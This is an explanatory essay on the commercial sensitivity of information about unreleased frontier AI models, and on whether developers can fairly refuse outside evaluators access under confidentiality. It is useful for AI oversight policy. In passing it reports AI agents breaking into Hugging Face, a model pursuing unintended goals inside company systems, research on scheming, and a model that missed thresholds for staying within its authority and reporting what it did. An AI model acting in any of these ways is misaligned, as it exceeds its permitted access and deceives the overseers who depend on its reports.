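# Competitive and Market Sensitivity of Information About Unreleased Frontier AI Capabilities

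## What is kept secret before a model is released, and who asks to see it

Frontier AI models are among the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. A handful of companies build them, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and each works with a new model for weeks or months before its customers can. An internal model is one that the developer has trained, and may already use for its own research and programming, but has not released to the public. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, based on more than two dozen sources, that many employees doubt whether their companies can safely release their strongest internal models.

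Developers treat most facts about unreleased models as confidential, usually citing the commercial risk that rivals or investors could use the information. People who study the dangers of AI want to see these models before release and offer to keep what they learn confidential. Whether that offer should satisfy the developer depends on what is secret and from whom.

### From training to release

A model first learns from a very large body of text (pretraining). The developer then shapes its behaviour in further rounds (post-training), saving snapshots, or checkpoints, along the way. The company can use an early checkpoint internally while later ones are still in training, so training has no single end date.

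Claude Mythos Preview is a well-documented case. Anthropic reports in the model's *System Card* (2026), a technical document of about 240 pages, that early signs in training pointed to very strong general abilities. For the first time, the company held a 24-hour review of a model's behaviour before letting staff at large use it, because the model might damage internal systems. Until then, mainly the people training and reviewing the model knew about its abilities. The first early version went into general internal use on 24 February 2026. Outside groups, including some government bodies, also tested the model before release for risks such as cyberattacks and loss of human control. The model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help, and Anthropic decided against general release. On 7 April, six weeks after the first internal use, it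 announced that a small number of partner organisations would get the model for defensive security work. Everyone else learned what the model could do from the *System Card* that day, but did not get access to it.

Knowledge of an unreleased model spreads in steps, from the training team to the rest of the company, then to outside testers, partners and the public. Much of the company may have been using the model for weeks before an outside tester gets access.

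Testers often get little time with a model before its release. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, collects the published figures, which an AI model researched and a person spot-checked. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, received a first checkpoint of OpenAI's GPT-5 on 10 July 2025, four weeks before release. The British government's AI Security Institute had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, and its American counterpart had a week. SecureBio, which tests for biological risks, examined GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026. Many other testing periods have not been published, so these may not be typical. For comparison, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations.

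Internal use can go on for much longer. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) describes months of it as normal, citing an OpenAI model that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad but was still months from release. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that on 4 December 2026 Anthropic published charts of its progress since 2023 that included three unreleased models, dated August, September and November. The August model had by then been inside the company for more than three months.

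Some internal models may never be released. IT之家's *消息称OpenAI与Anthropic员工警告：内部AI模型能力过于强大，无法安全发布* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Axios story by Mills, mentions a debate at OpenAI and Anthropic about keeping future frontier models for internal use only. Such a model would have no release date to protect, but its other secrets could last longer because rivals couldn't buy access and test it themselves.

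### Five kinds of information

Anthropic and OpenAI have both recently voluntarily disclosed the most basic fact about an internal model, that it exists. Two weeks before Anthropic's charts appeared, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published similar charts that included an unreleased November model.

A tester can sometimes guess a model's release date. The British institute began work on Claude Opus 4.5 on 13 November 2025, by miclchen's account, and Anthropic released the model eleven days later. Anyone who knows that testing windows are short can infer that a launch is close when a near-final checkpoint arrives. An outsider who sees a model early in its development learns much less about timing.

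What the model can do is also kept secret, whether it is shown by a set of test scores or one striking result. This too can become public while the model remains unreleased. IT之家 cites one such result as public evidence of how strong the unreleased models are. According to its report, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to find a route to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old.

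A fourth kind of information is how fast the developer's research as a whole is speeding up, particularly because AI now does part of the work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice its earlier rate, as measured by an index that combines many test scores. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and that METR would not have been surprised if the true speed-up were nearer 1.3 or 3.

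An outsider cannot easily produce such a number. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR noted that an earlier Anthropic report on the subject had relied on the company's own test suites of AI research tasks, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration, and a survey of how staff used the models.

A company can publish a conclusion but keep its nuances confidential. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of Anthropic's August 2026 report. In the public version, Anthropic described a marked speed-up from AI, but by less than a factor of two. In the private version, which METR read, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true factor was above two.

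Know-how covers the training methods, data and model design that a developer used to achieve a capability. A rival who has the training method can start copying it, while one who has only heard that a model is good at mathematics still has to work out how to build one. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives "compute or training information" as an example of commercially sensitive material, and this is mostly know-how.

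Pre-release capability information here means nonpublic facts about whether a model exists, when it will ship, what it can do and how fast the developer is improving. The term covers know-how, such as training methods, only where developers bundle it with these facts, as they often do. Anthropic had the right to remove nonpublic material from METR's November assessment, and described its cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." That is a better reason for withholding a training method than a growth rate, but readers cannot tell how much of the missing evidence was of either kind.

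Giving testers access to measure a model's capabilities can sometimes also expose technical know-how. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that a tester who can see the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words may be able to work out its size and parts of its design.

Stealing a model is a different harm from leaking information about it, because a thief who copies its weights (the numbers that training produces) gets the capability itself.

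### Who asks for access, and why

An outside safety researcher is anyone who studies AI risk or works to reduce it but is not employed by the developer. These researchers ask for early access for two different purposes.

Some of the people who ask to see an unreleased model work for evaluators, outside organisations that test a developer's models or review its safety practices. They want early access because a model can do damage before it is released. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* lists the ways this can happen: outsiders may steal the model, employees may misuse it, or the model may pursue goals that nobody intended while it has access to the company's systems. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo Research, another evaluator, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing*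 (2026) that testing the finished model could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development.

This reasoning leads to embedded evaluation, in which outside staff work inside the developer's offices or systems for weeks or months. METR assessed Anthropic this way. According to Bot Mutiny, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October 2026, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power and headcount. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and desks in October.

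OpenAI followed in November with four outside groups, named in its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to look at training, testing and internal use (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). The nonprofit lab Transluce has six weeks, and its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* mentions access to at least one model that exists only inside the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI's list of what assessors may receive, depending on the task, which includes checkpoints, source code, training data and conversations with the engineers. People with this access can come across know-how as well as all four kinds of pre-release capability information, whether or not they need it.

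Other researchers want to work with the model rather than evaluate it. They would use it as an assistant in safety research, where a stronger model gets more done, or run experiments on it that an ordinary customer account does not permit. One researcher from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, became a contractor at Anthropic to get employee-level access to models for experiments on scheming, in which a model conceals its aims from the people who train it.

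A researcher who only sends prompts to the model and reads the answers will learn that it exists and a good deal about what it can do. The researcher has little need to know the launch date, the pace of the company's research or the training method, so the developer can withhold them. Charnock and colleagues similarly divide access into what a person may do with the model, what the person learns about it and how long the person has. A reason for not letting an embedded evaluator read source code may therefore be a weak reason for refusing a researcher prompt-only access.

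### Showing something in confidence and publishing it

A developer can share information with an outsider without publishing it. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that auditors see nonpublic information under strict conditions, with the full report going to the company's board and a summary or redacted version to the public. They note that companies already share sensitive material this way with financial auditors, prospective buyers and the security firms they hire to break into their systems.

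Redaction is the removal of nonpublic information from a report before publication, at the developer's demand. How much a developer removes varies. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, but the public version had passages removed. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, state that Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their October review and did neither. For the November assessment, METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Since METR's staff had seen that evidence, Anthropic evidently thought it safe to share with some outsiders but not to publish.

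A recent exchange of letters in Britain shows how easily the question of whether to publish information can be confused with whether to share it in confidence. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the unredacted METR report. Pip White, the company's head for the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December 2026. White (2026) wrote that the redacted material was "highly commercially sensitive" and could accelerate other AI developers. Byrne (2026) replied the same day. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing the material, but said the committee could still see it in confidence, and asked again on those terms.

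Byrne's reasoning is right. If Anthropic published the evidence, rivals would read it, and any harm would follow directly. If Anthropic showed it to someone in confidence, harm would follow only if the recipient leaked it, lost it to a hacker, or carried it to another developer. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators who work for several companies could pass on what they have learned without meaning to. White's letter takes an argument against publication and applies it to confidential sharing. There may be good reasons to trust a committee of politicians less than an evaluator under contract, but the letter doesn't include any.

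A developer who refuses to give outsiders access under a confidentiality agreement has to show that a leak from them to rivals is likely enough, and would be harmful enough, to matter. It also has to account for the chance that rivals will learn the information another way, or that the developer will announce it within weeks, since either would limit the harm a leak could do.

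## Establishing what a developer says would be harmed

A developer that calls information about an unreleased model commercially sensitive may mean that disclosure would lead a rival to launch sooner, copy a training method or change its research plans. It may also mean that traders would buy or sell a partner's shares. These harms affect different people and last for different lengths of time, so it matters which of them the developer means.

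### What developers have said

When Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026 that METR's staff would get employee-like access, it explained why it does not publish everything that bears on safety. It wrote that some of this material could help malicious actors and some is "commercially sensitive, like compute or training information". (Compute is the computing power used to train and run models.) Anthropic gave this as a reason to bring in evaluators, who could examine what the public could not and report their conclusions, so the statement is weak support for keeping evaluators out.

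Two days earlier, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI feared evaluators' embedded staff "could take proprietary information to rivals". The journalists were paraphrasing two anonymous people who knew about the talks, so this is weaker evidence of the companies' views than a signed statement would be. Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, summarises the companies' replies, which addressed control over publication but not the fear of leaks. Another source told Reuters that material developers regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk.

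The argument dates back to at least March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, then its strongest model, along with the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI withheld the model's design and size, the hardware and compute used, how it built the dataset, and the training method, citing "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications". Because it gave the two reasons together, readers cannot tell how much each one counted. Despite these reasons against publishing, OpenAI planned to share further technical details with third parties who could advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness.

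Anthropic made a similar argument that June in its *AI Accountability Policy Comment* (2023), submitted to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, an American government agency that had asked for views on holding AI companies to account. The company warned that audits, especially by third parties, can expose trade secrets and so "accelerate race dynamics" between developers or hostile states. It recommended giving auditors only the minimum they need to verify a system's properties and holding them to strict security practices. Anthropic also recommended compulsory outside testing before release. It proposed a confidential government register in which developers would enter their computing infrastructure and intended completion date before starting a large training run, so it was evidently willing to share these details with a government.

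The most specific statement comes from OpenAI's explanation of why it published internal measurements of how well its models predict text. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) acknowledged that releasing them "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand", but judged that the urgent need for shared safety measures outweighed this concern.

Some outsiders accept that secrecy benefits developers. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, compared seven models from five companies on 21 measures of transparency. Discussing the results in Tech Brew's *Report points to gaps in what tech companies share about AI models*, its analyst David Robusto said, "There is a large competitive advantage to be gained from secrecy." Robusto has no obvious motive to flatter the companies, though he was describing their incentives from outside. He also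 attributed thin documentation to the time and money it takes to write up every update. A developer may therefore be silent about a model simply because nobody has written the document.

### Know-how, strategy, timing and markets

Most of these statements concern know-how. Almost all the details OpenAI withheld about GPT-4 were about how it had built the model, as is most "compute or training information". Anthropic said it cut material from METR's November assessment because the material could accelerate other developers, and White repeated this reason to the British parliamentary committee. That most naturally describes information a rival could use to build models, although a striking growth rate might also lead a rival to spend more.

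Pachocki's concern is strategic, because a competitor who knows where OpenAI stands can guess where the company has put its effort and how far ahead or behind it is. Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi (2026), made such inferences within days in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, using a chart that was also available to rivals. On the published measure, GPT-5.2 was little better than GPT-4, which was almost three years older. Mowshowitz concluded that nearly all of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 had come from post-training and the move to models that reason step by step. Pretraining then started to improve again with GPT-5.3, and there was a further gap between GPT-6.2 and the next internal model.

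None of the statements quoted here mentions a launch date or the share price of a partner or investor. Reuters linked trade secrets to money by adding its own context, that the companies were seeking trillion-dollar valuations in possible stock-market listings, but this concerned the value of the developers. Claims about timing and markets may still be sound. A rival would like to know when a competing product will launch. But a developer that refuses a researcher for either reason has to justify that reason separately, because its published reasons for protecting training methods don't cover it.

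### What a testable claim has to name

An outsider can check a claim of sensitivity only if the developer says which fact is sensitive, who would use it and how, and when it will stop being sensitive. The examples in this table are invented.

| Kind of claim | The fact | Who would use it, and how | Sensitive until |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | The model goes on sale on 3 March | A rival's product team, by launching or cutting prices a week earlier | 3 March |
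| Strategy | The company has moved most of its compute from pretraining to post-training | A rival's research leaders, by making the same move | Rivals can infer the change from released models |
| Know-how | The mix of data in the latest pretraining run | A rival's training team, by using a similar mix in its next run | Rivals find an equally good mix themselves |
| Market effect | The model outperforms a listed software company's main product | A trader, by selling that company's shares | The developer announces the result |

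Each part of the claim affects what the developer can reasonably refuse. If the sensitive fact is a launch date, the developer can withhold the date and still let a researcher use the model. If the developer fears use by a rival's training team, a researcher who has no dealings with rivals poses less of a risk than one who is about to join a rival. How a rival would use the fact determines how large the loss could be. If a restriction makes sense for only three weeks, an end date keeps it from lasting three years.

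The developers' public statements fall short of this standard by different amounts. In its October announcement, Anthropic named two broad categories of information but no user, use or end date. When it explained its redactions, it named a user (other AI developers) and an effect (acceleration), but not the facts or how long they would stay useful. Reuters reported a fear that embedded staff would carry "proprietary information" to rivals. That identifies a user and a route, but the information could be almost anything. Pachocki came closest. He named the measurements, the competitors who would read them and what they would learn, but not what they would then do. His is also the only case here in which the developer openly weighed the harm, and it decided to publish.

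A developer can usually name the kind of information it wants to protect without revealing the information itself. For example, it can say "the mix of training data" without saying what the mix is. This can be difficult. METR found some of Anthropic's redactions hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove, but it was still able to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Where even the category would reveal too much, the developer can explain itself after the researcher has signed a confidentiality agreement.

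### What developers publish about unreleased work

Developers also publish a good deal about unreleased models when they choose to. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced the unreleased Claude Mythos Preview in April, compared the model with Claude Opus 4.6, the company's next-best model, on a cybersecurity test and reported the highest scores of any model so far on a range of programming tasks. It described specific flaws the model had found, including one that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. It gave the price participants would pay once their free credits ran out, which was $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). It also mentioned plans for an "upcoming Claude Opus model" with new safeguards, but gave no date.

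Anthropic named eleven other organisations that would use Mythos Preview, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Google, and extended access to more than 40 others. Many of the partners had already been using it for several weeks. Google's DeepMind division builds frontier models that compete with Anthropic's, and participants could reach Mythos Preview through Google's cloud business, among other channels. Anthropic evidently judged that the benefits of giving a competitor's parent company access to an unreleased model outweighed the commercial risk. The partners received access for a defined purpose, and using a model does not reveal how Anthropic trained it, but an outside safety researcher who wants only to use a model could accept the same limits.

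OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November 2026, gives figures on the company's own research. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's AI agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help. The success rate was 79% for checking on training runs, but only about 25% for complex programming of the systems that run finished models. Udinmwen also reports that some researchers were using up to $23,000 worth of AI agents a day. A competitor can learn from these numbers how far OpenAI has got in automating its research, where the automation still fails and roughly what the heaviest use costs.

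Four days later Pachocki published OpenAI's perplexity figures. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token in a text. If a model gives the *N* tokens that actually come next the probabilities p₁, p₂, … up to p_N, its average loss is

L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

and its perplexity is e^L. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing blindly among eight equally likely options. Lower is better. On 4 December, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's equivalent curve. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, noted that "Labs rarely share this kind of data" and that loss can help forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

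The curves would therefore be informative to a rival, but not precise. They leave out everything a model gains from later training. Developers also divide text into tokens differently and test on different material, as thezvi points out, so scores from different companies are not directly comparable, and a trend within one company is easier to interpret than a gap between two.

Anthropic has gone further still by disclosing information about its compute. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gave a snapshot of how much of its AI research AI performs, how well it oversees its agents, and how it allocates its compute. Yet compute is one of the two examples of commercially sensitive information in its October announcement. The disclosure is hard to reconcile with the announcement if "compute" means every fact about computing power, but the two are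 compatible if the sensitive part is narrower, such as the total or the amount used in a particular training run.

These disclosures cover the existence of internal models, their test results, their prices, the pace of research and part of how a company divides its resources. They do not include instructions for training a model. In the GPT-4 report, OpenAI similarly published the model's scores on dozens of exams and a chart of how its loss fell as compute rose, but rescaled the chart's compute axis so that GPT-4 stood at 1. Readers could see the trend but not how much compute the company had used.

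### Why a company publishes some results and withholds others

The developers in these cases may still have had something to lose. "Discretionary Disclosure" (1983), by the accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia, explains why. It models a manager with private information about a company's value who is deciding whether to disclose it. Disclosure hurts the company because competitors can use the information, but silence also hurts it because investors wonder what it is hiding. Verrecchia's version uses a bell-shaped distribution of values, but a simpler version gives the same kind of result.

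Suppose a company has a research result worth *v*. Investors know the company has a result, but they know only that *v* is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If the company publishes, it must tell the truth, and rivals' use of the result costs it *c*, so investors value the company at *v* − *c*. If it stays silent, they value it at the average *v* of the results that companies would keep quiet about.

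Say that companies stay silent whenever *v* is below some threshold *t*. The hidden results are spread evenly between 0 and *t*, so their average is *t*/2, and investors put that value on every silent company. A company exactly at the threshold must do equally well either way. If it did better by publishing, companies slightly below it would publish too, and *t* would not be the threshold. So

t − c = t/2, which gives t = 2c.

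With a cost of 0.1, the threshold is 0.2. A company with a result worth 0.5 is valued at 0.4 if it publishes and 0.1 if it stays silent, so it publishes despite the cost. A company with a result worth 0.15 would be valued at 0.05 if it published, so it stays silent and is valued at 0.1. One company in five stays silent. If publishing cost nothing, the threshold would fall to zero. Companies with the best results would publish first, investors would lower their valuation of those still silent, and the next best would then publish, until only the worst was left.

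In this model, companies publish when *v* is at least 2*c*, so publication shows only that the cost was at most half the result's value. A company that publishes a result worth 0.6 may be facing any cost up to 0.3. Pachocki's explanation fits this well, because he named a cost and said that something else outweighed it. His reason was safety rather than OpenAI's market value, but the model can include this as a benefit *b* that the company gets from publishing, which changes the threshold to 2(*c* − *b*). With a cost of 0.1 and a benefit of 0.04, the threshold falls from 0.2 to 0.12, and the company publishes more results.

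The model also helps explain why developers publish test scores but keep training methods secret. Once the cost of disclosure reaches 0.5, the threshold reaches 1 and nobody publishes, because even a company with the best possible result would be left with no more than 0.5, the value investors would give it if it stayed silent. If a test score costs little to reveal and a training method costs a great deal, it makes sense for the same company to publish most of its scores and none of its methods.

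In this model, companies hide their worst results. If real developers do the same, some of what they call sensitive may only be disappointing. That matters to safety researchers, who may be looking for the failures that a company would rather not discuss. OpenAI's publication of the 25% success rate counts against a simple version of this suspicion. The assumption of a fixed cost may also be wrong, because the best results may teach rivals the most, which would give a company reason to hide its successes too. The pressure to publish also depends on outsiders knowing that there is something to publish, because they won't judge a company less favorably for withholding results about an AI model they have never heard of.

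When one company discloses a figure, a rival's silence can become more noticeable. On 30 November, after OpenAI had published its perplexity figures, thezvi called on Anthropic and Google to do the same. Anthropic did so four days later. Kaplan described the decision as responding in kind and said the aim was to work together on shared measures. The sequence alone doesn't prove that pressure influenced the decision, but it does suggest that a company gives away less of an advantage by publishing a figure when a competitor has already revealed the same kind.

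A developer can therefore fairly reply that publishing some information doesn't mean it has nothing left to protect. When it publishes, it chooses which facts to release, in how much detail, and when. A researcher with access to an internal model may learn something the company had not chosen to reveal, or learn it months before the company was ready to publish. Anthropic's decision to publish one curve does not oblige it to publish the underlying data or the next model's score.

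The reply rebuts the argument that a company which publishes some results can have no secrets left, but it does not establish that any particular fact is sensitive. Once OpenAI has disclosed that its next model exists and roughly how well it predicts text, the company can hardly refuse a researcher access to keep those two facts secret. It might still refuse because the researcher would see the training data. A company can also publish how it divides its compute and have good reason to hide the total, but if it turns a researcher away on grounds of "compute", it should say which of the two the researcher would have seen.

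## Working out what a rival could do with the information

Information about an unreleased model harms a developer commercially only when somebody acts on it. A rival might bring forward its own launch, cut its prices, move its researchers to an approach it now knows to work, or hire the people who developed that approach. Customers can also cause a loss by putting off a purchase until the better model arrives.

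### Moving a launch

Suppose a rival learns that a developer will release a model on Tuesday. The rival launches its own model on Monday, or at the same hour on Tuesday, and customers compare the two. The developer gets less attention and fewer new customers than if it had launched alone.

The clearest documented case comes from Reuters' *OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which cites four people familiar with the matter. They said OpenAI heard in late 2022 that Anthropic was working on a chatbot. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees to fast-track a competing product, and ChatGPT came out two weeks later. OpenAI apparently acted on little more than the existence of the project, and Anthropic may have lost the chance to be first with the product that began the AI boom. But nobody can train a frontier model in two weeks, so OpenAI must already have had a suitable one. The news therefore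 changed the timing of OpenAI's launch but not its ability to build the product.

In the cases from 2025 and 2026, rivals mostly seem to have reacted to models that were already public. After Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, Altman declared a "code red" to improve ChatGPT. Windows Central's *OpenAI is racing to give ChatGPT a flashy upgrade* (2025) quotes Tom Warren of The Verge, who reported that OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-5.2 later in December but moved it forward because of competitors. OpenAI released it on 11 December. *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* (Kahn, 2025) quotes Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, saying of the code red, "that's not the reason it is coming out this week in particular". Customers had been testing the model for several weeks, so OpenAI had probably finished it before the code red. Warren and Simo could both be largely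 right, since a company can spend months on a model and still move its release date by a week or two.

OpenAI may have had some warning about Gemini 3. Palazzolo's *Why OpenAI Should Worry About Google's Pretraining Prowess* describes a memo in which Altman told researchers to expect "rough vibes". According to The Decoder, the memo followed reports that Google had leapfrogged OpenAI's development methods. Sharma (2025) wrote on 24 November that it had circulated shortly before Gemini 3's launch, while Fortune (2025) implied on 2 December that Altman sent it afterwards. If Sharma is right, the warning did not help OpenAI much, because GPT-5.2 still came out about three weeks after Gemini 3.

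On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex just after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, as Ropek (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches new agentic coding model*. MENA Startup Digest's *OpenAI Unveils Powerful GPT-5.3 Codex Minutes After Anthropic's Own Launch* reports that both companies had planned to launch at 10 a.m. Pacific time and that Anthropic launched 15 minutes early. If this is correct, Anthropic probably knew or guessed OpenAI's plan, but gained only 15 minutes by acting on it.

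On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI followed within minutes with GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, according to *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5* (Riley, 2026). Three days earlier, a Reuters story in The Straits Times, *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026), had reported that Anthropic was weighing a release to counter OpenAI's flagship model, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI therefore had some public warning, but it didn't need to know the exact day, because a company with a finished model and a written announcement can wait for its rival to publish and then follow within minutes. Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs the AI benchmarking company Arena, told Reuters that whenever Anthropic releases something, "the bet will be that OpenAI is soon to follow", and vice versa.

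Some overlaps are probably chance. The CODEW's *AI Watch* (2026) counted releases from four developers within 72 hours in September 2026. In the five weeks from 3 September to 7 October, Anthropic and OpenAI each launched models or major products on about four days. If each had picked four of the 25 weekdays at random, the probability of at least one shared day would have been

1 − (21/25 × 20/24 × 19/23 × 18/22) ≈ 0.53.

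OpenAI and Anthropic both launched products on 7 October, which could easily be a coincidence. OpenAI gave ChatGPT an interface that builds charts, forms and small tools to suit the task, while Anthropic released Claude Haiku 5.5, a cheap model for high-volume work (吕, 2026, *一个抢入口一个拼低价，两大模型厂商同日上新*). These products hardly compete, and Anthropic had said publicly two weeks earlier that Haiku was coming.

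A third party's decision can produce the same pattern. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 became available on the same day in July. Platformer's *OpenAI's big launch — and bigger departure* remarks that the main question about any new model had lately been whether the Trump administration would allow people to use it. A deliberate response explains launches minutes apart better than chance or a government decision does.

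A leaked date may also turn out to be wrong. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but postponed it just before its developer conference on 29 September. 梁 (2026) reports in *你放假，AI在进化* that the model had missed OpenAI's safety thresholds for staying within its authority and telling users what it had done. A rival that had released a model early to get ahead of it would have rushed unnecessarily. Warren notes in his Verge report that OpenAI often moves its dates because of development problems, server capacity or rivals' announcements and leaks.

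A successful launch can shift a lot of spending. The Straits Times reported that within about two weeks of its release, GPT-6 Astra accounted for roughly 13% of the business AI spending tracked by the expense platform Ramp, against 8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable. But customers chose the model because they liked it, and these figures don't show how much OpenAI would have lost if Anthropic had launched something on the same day.

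### Changing prices and contract offers

A rival that learns a developer's price in advance can match it on launch day, or persuade customers to sign long contracts before they hear of the cheaper offer. The developer then loses sales or has to cut its price further.

Prices in this market already change quickly without leaks. On 22 September, Anthropic priced Opus 5.5 at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, 20% less than its predecessor. OpenAI halved its prices for the Sol and Luna lines, cutting Luna to $0.10 and $0.50, as Riley reports. Nolan (2026) reports in *What AI slowdown?* that each company said it was passing on savings from greater efficiency. Fifteen days later, Anthropic launched Haiku 5.5 at exactly Luna's prices for requests of up to 100,000 tokens, 90% less than the previous Haiku.

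The match may be a coincidence, but it looks like a response to a public price. If Anthropic had known Luna's price beforehand, it might have cut the price of its existing small model the day Luna launched. OpenAI would then have lost up to fifteen days as the cheaper supplier. A response can also take much longer. *Anthropic debuts updated Claude Fable and Mythos models* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic priced Fable 5.2 at 20% less than GPT-6 Astra in November, two months after Astra went on sale.

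Contract offers could do more lasting damage, though outsiders rarely see their terms. Investors told Reuters that large companies take a long time to replace an established supplier, so few would switch because a rival had a few days' warning. But a customer who signs a one-year contract with the rival just before the developer's launch may be unavailable to the developer for that year. The developer can keep its prices and sales plans from outside researchers, as it can with launch dates.

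### Redirecting research or hiring the team

A rival that learns an approach works can move people and computing power to it. If the rival then reaches the same capability sooner, the developer has less time to sell something nobody else offers.

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, shows roughly how long a rival can take to match a new capability. OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason step by step before answering, in September 2024. DeepSeek released R1 about four months later, in January 2025, and Fortune (2025) described it as mimicking the reasoning of OpenAI's models. DeepSeek may have begun its work before o1 appeared, in which case it needed more than four months. It could also study a working product, from which a rival can learn more than from a leaked test score.

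Gemini 3 is a less clear case. Many people in the field had believed that developers could gain little more from pretraining, so when Google's researchers said they had improved it, rivals learned that it was still worth pursuing. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Braces for Turbulence as Google Surges*, OpenAI was working on a model codenamed Shallotpeat to fix problems in its own pretraining. But The Rundown's *OpenAI braces for "rough vibes"* reports that OpenAI had already struggled with pretraining when scaling up GPT-5. GPT-5.2, which had been in development for many months, also included pretraining improvements. OpenAI therefore already knew about the problem, though Google's success may have made the work more urgent.

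A rival that hired the people who built a capability would gain more than a research direction, because they know how they built it. Such hiring is hard to document, since companies seldom explain why they approached someone. The rival would need the engineers' names, which a test score doesn't include. An evaluator who has spent weeks interviewing them could supply the names, but a researcher who has only sent prompts to the model usually could not.

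### Customers who wait

If customers learn that a much better model is a month away, they may postpone a purchase. The developer would then lose a month of revenue from them, or all of it if they chose a rival in the meantime. People sometimes call this the Osborne effect, after a computer maker whose sales reputedly collapsed in 1983 once customers heard about its next machine.

The effect is probably weaker for AI models than for computers. A business that pays per token can use today's model and switch to the new one the day it's released, so it gains little by waiting. The risk is greater when a customer is about to sign an annual contract or rebuild its software around one supplier's model. The Business Index's *AI's Biggest Labs Are Racing So Fast Buyers Can't Keep Up* (2026) describes buyers struggling to choose among models released in the same week, but that isn't evidence that they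 delayed their spending.

Developers do not always act as if they fear such delays. Nolan reports that when Anthropic released Opus 5.5, it told customers to expect two more models in the same family "over the coming weeks". An early announcement can even help a developer, because a customer who is considering leaving may stay for the next model. A leak that reaches only one rival would not cause customers to wait, because they would not have heard about the model.

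### How long a rival needs

A rival's head start is the number of days before release during which it already knows a given fact. Call this *h*, and let *r* be the number of days the rival needs to respond. If it learns the fact only on release day, its response arrives *r* days after the release. If it learns the fact earlier and starts at once, the response arrives

r − h

days after the release, or before it if *h* is larger than *r*. The leak therefore brings the response forward by at most *h* days.

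If a rival's research project needs 120 days, a 30-day head start lets it finish 90 days after the release instead of 120, so every day of warning is useful. A rival that already has a finished model and needs three days to launch it gains little from the other 27 days, unless it wants to launch first, as OpenAI did in 2022. If the developer never releases the model, the head start, *h*, ends when the fact becomes public in some other way.

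| Information | What a rival could do | Time it needs | Sensitive until |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model exists | Hurry out a similar product that it can already build | About two weeks for ChatGPT | The developer announces the model |
| Release date | Launch first or at the same moment | Minutes to days with a finished model | The release, or a postponement |
| Price | Match it, or sign up customers first | Days to weeks | The developer publishes the price |
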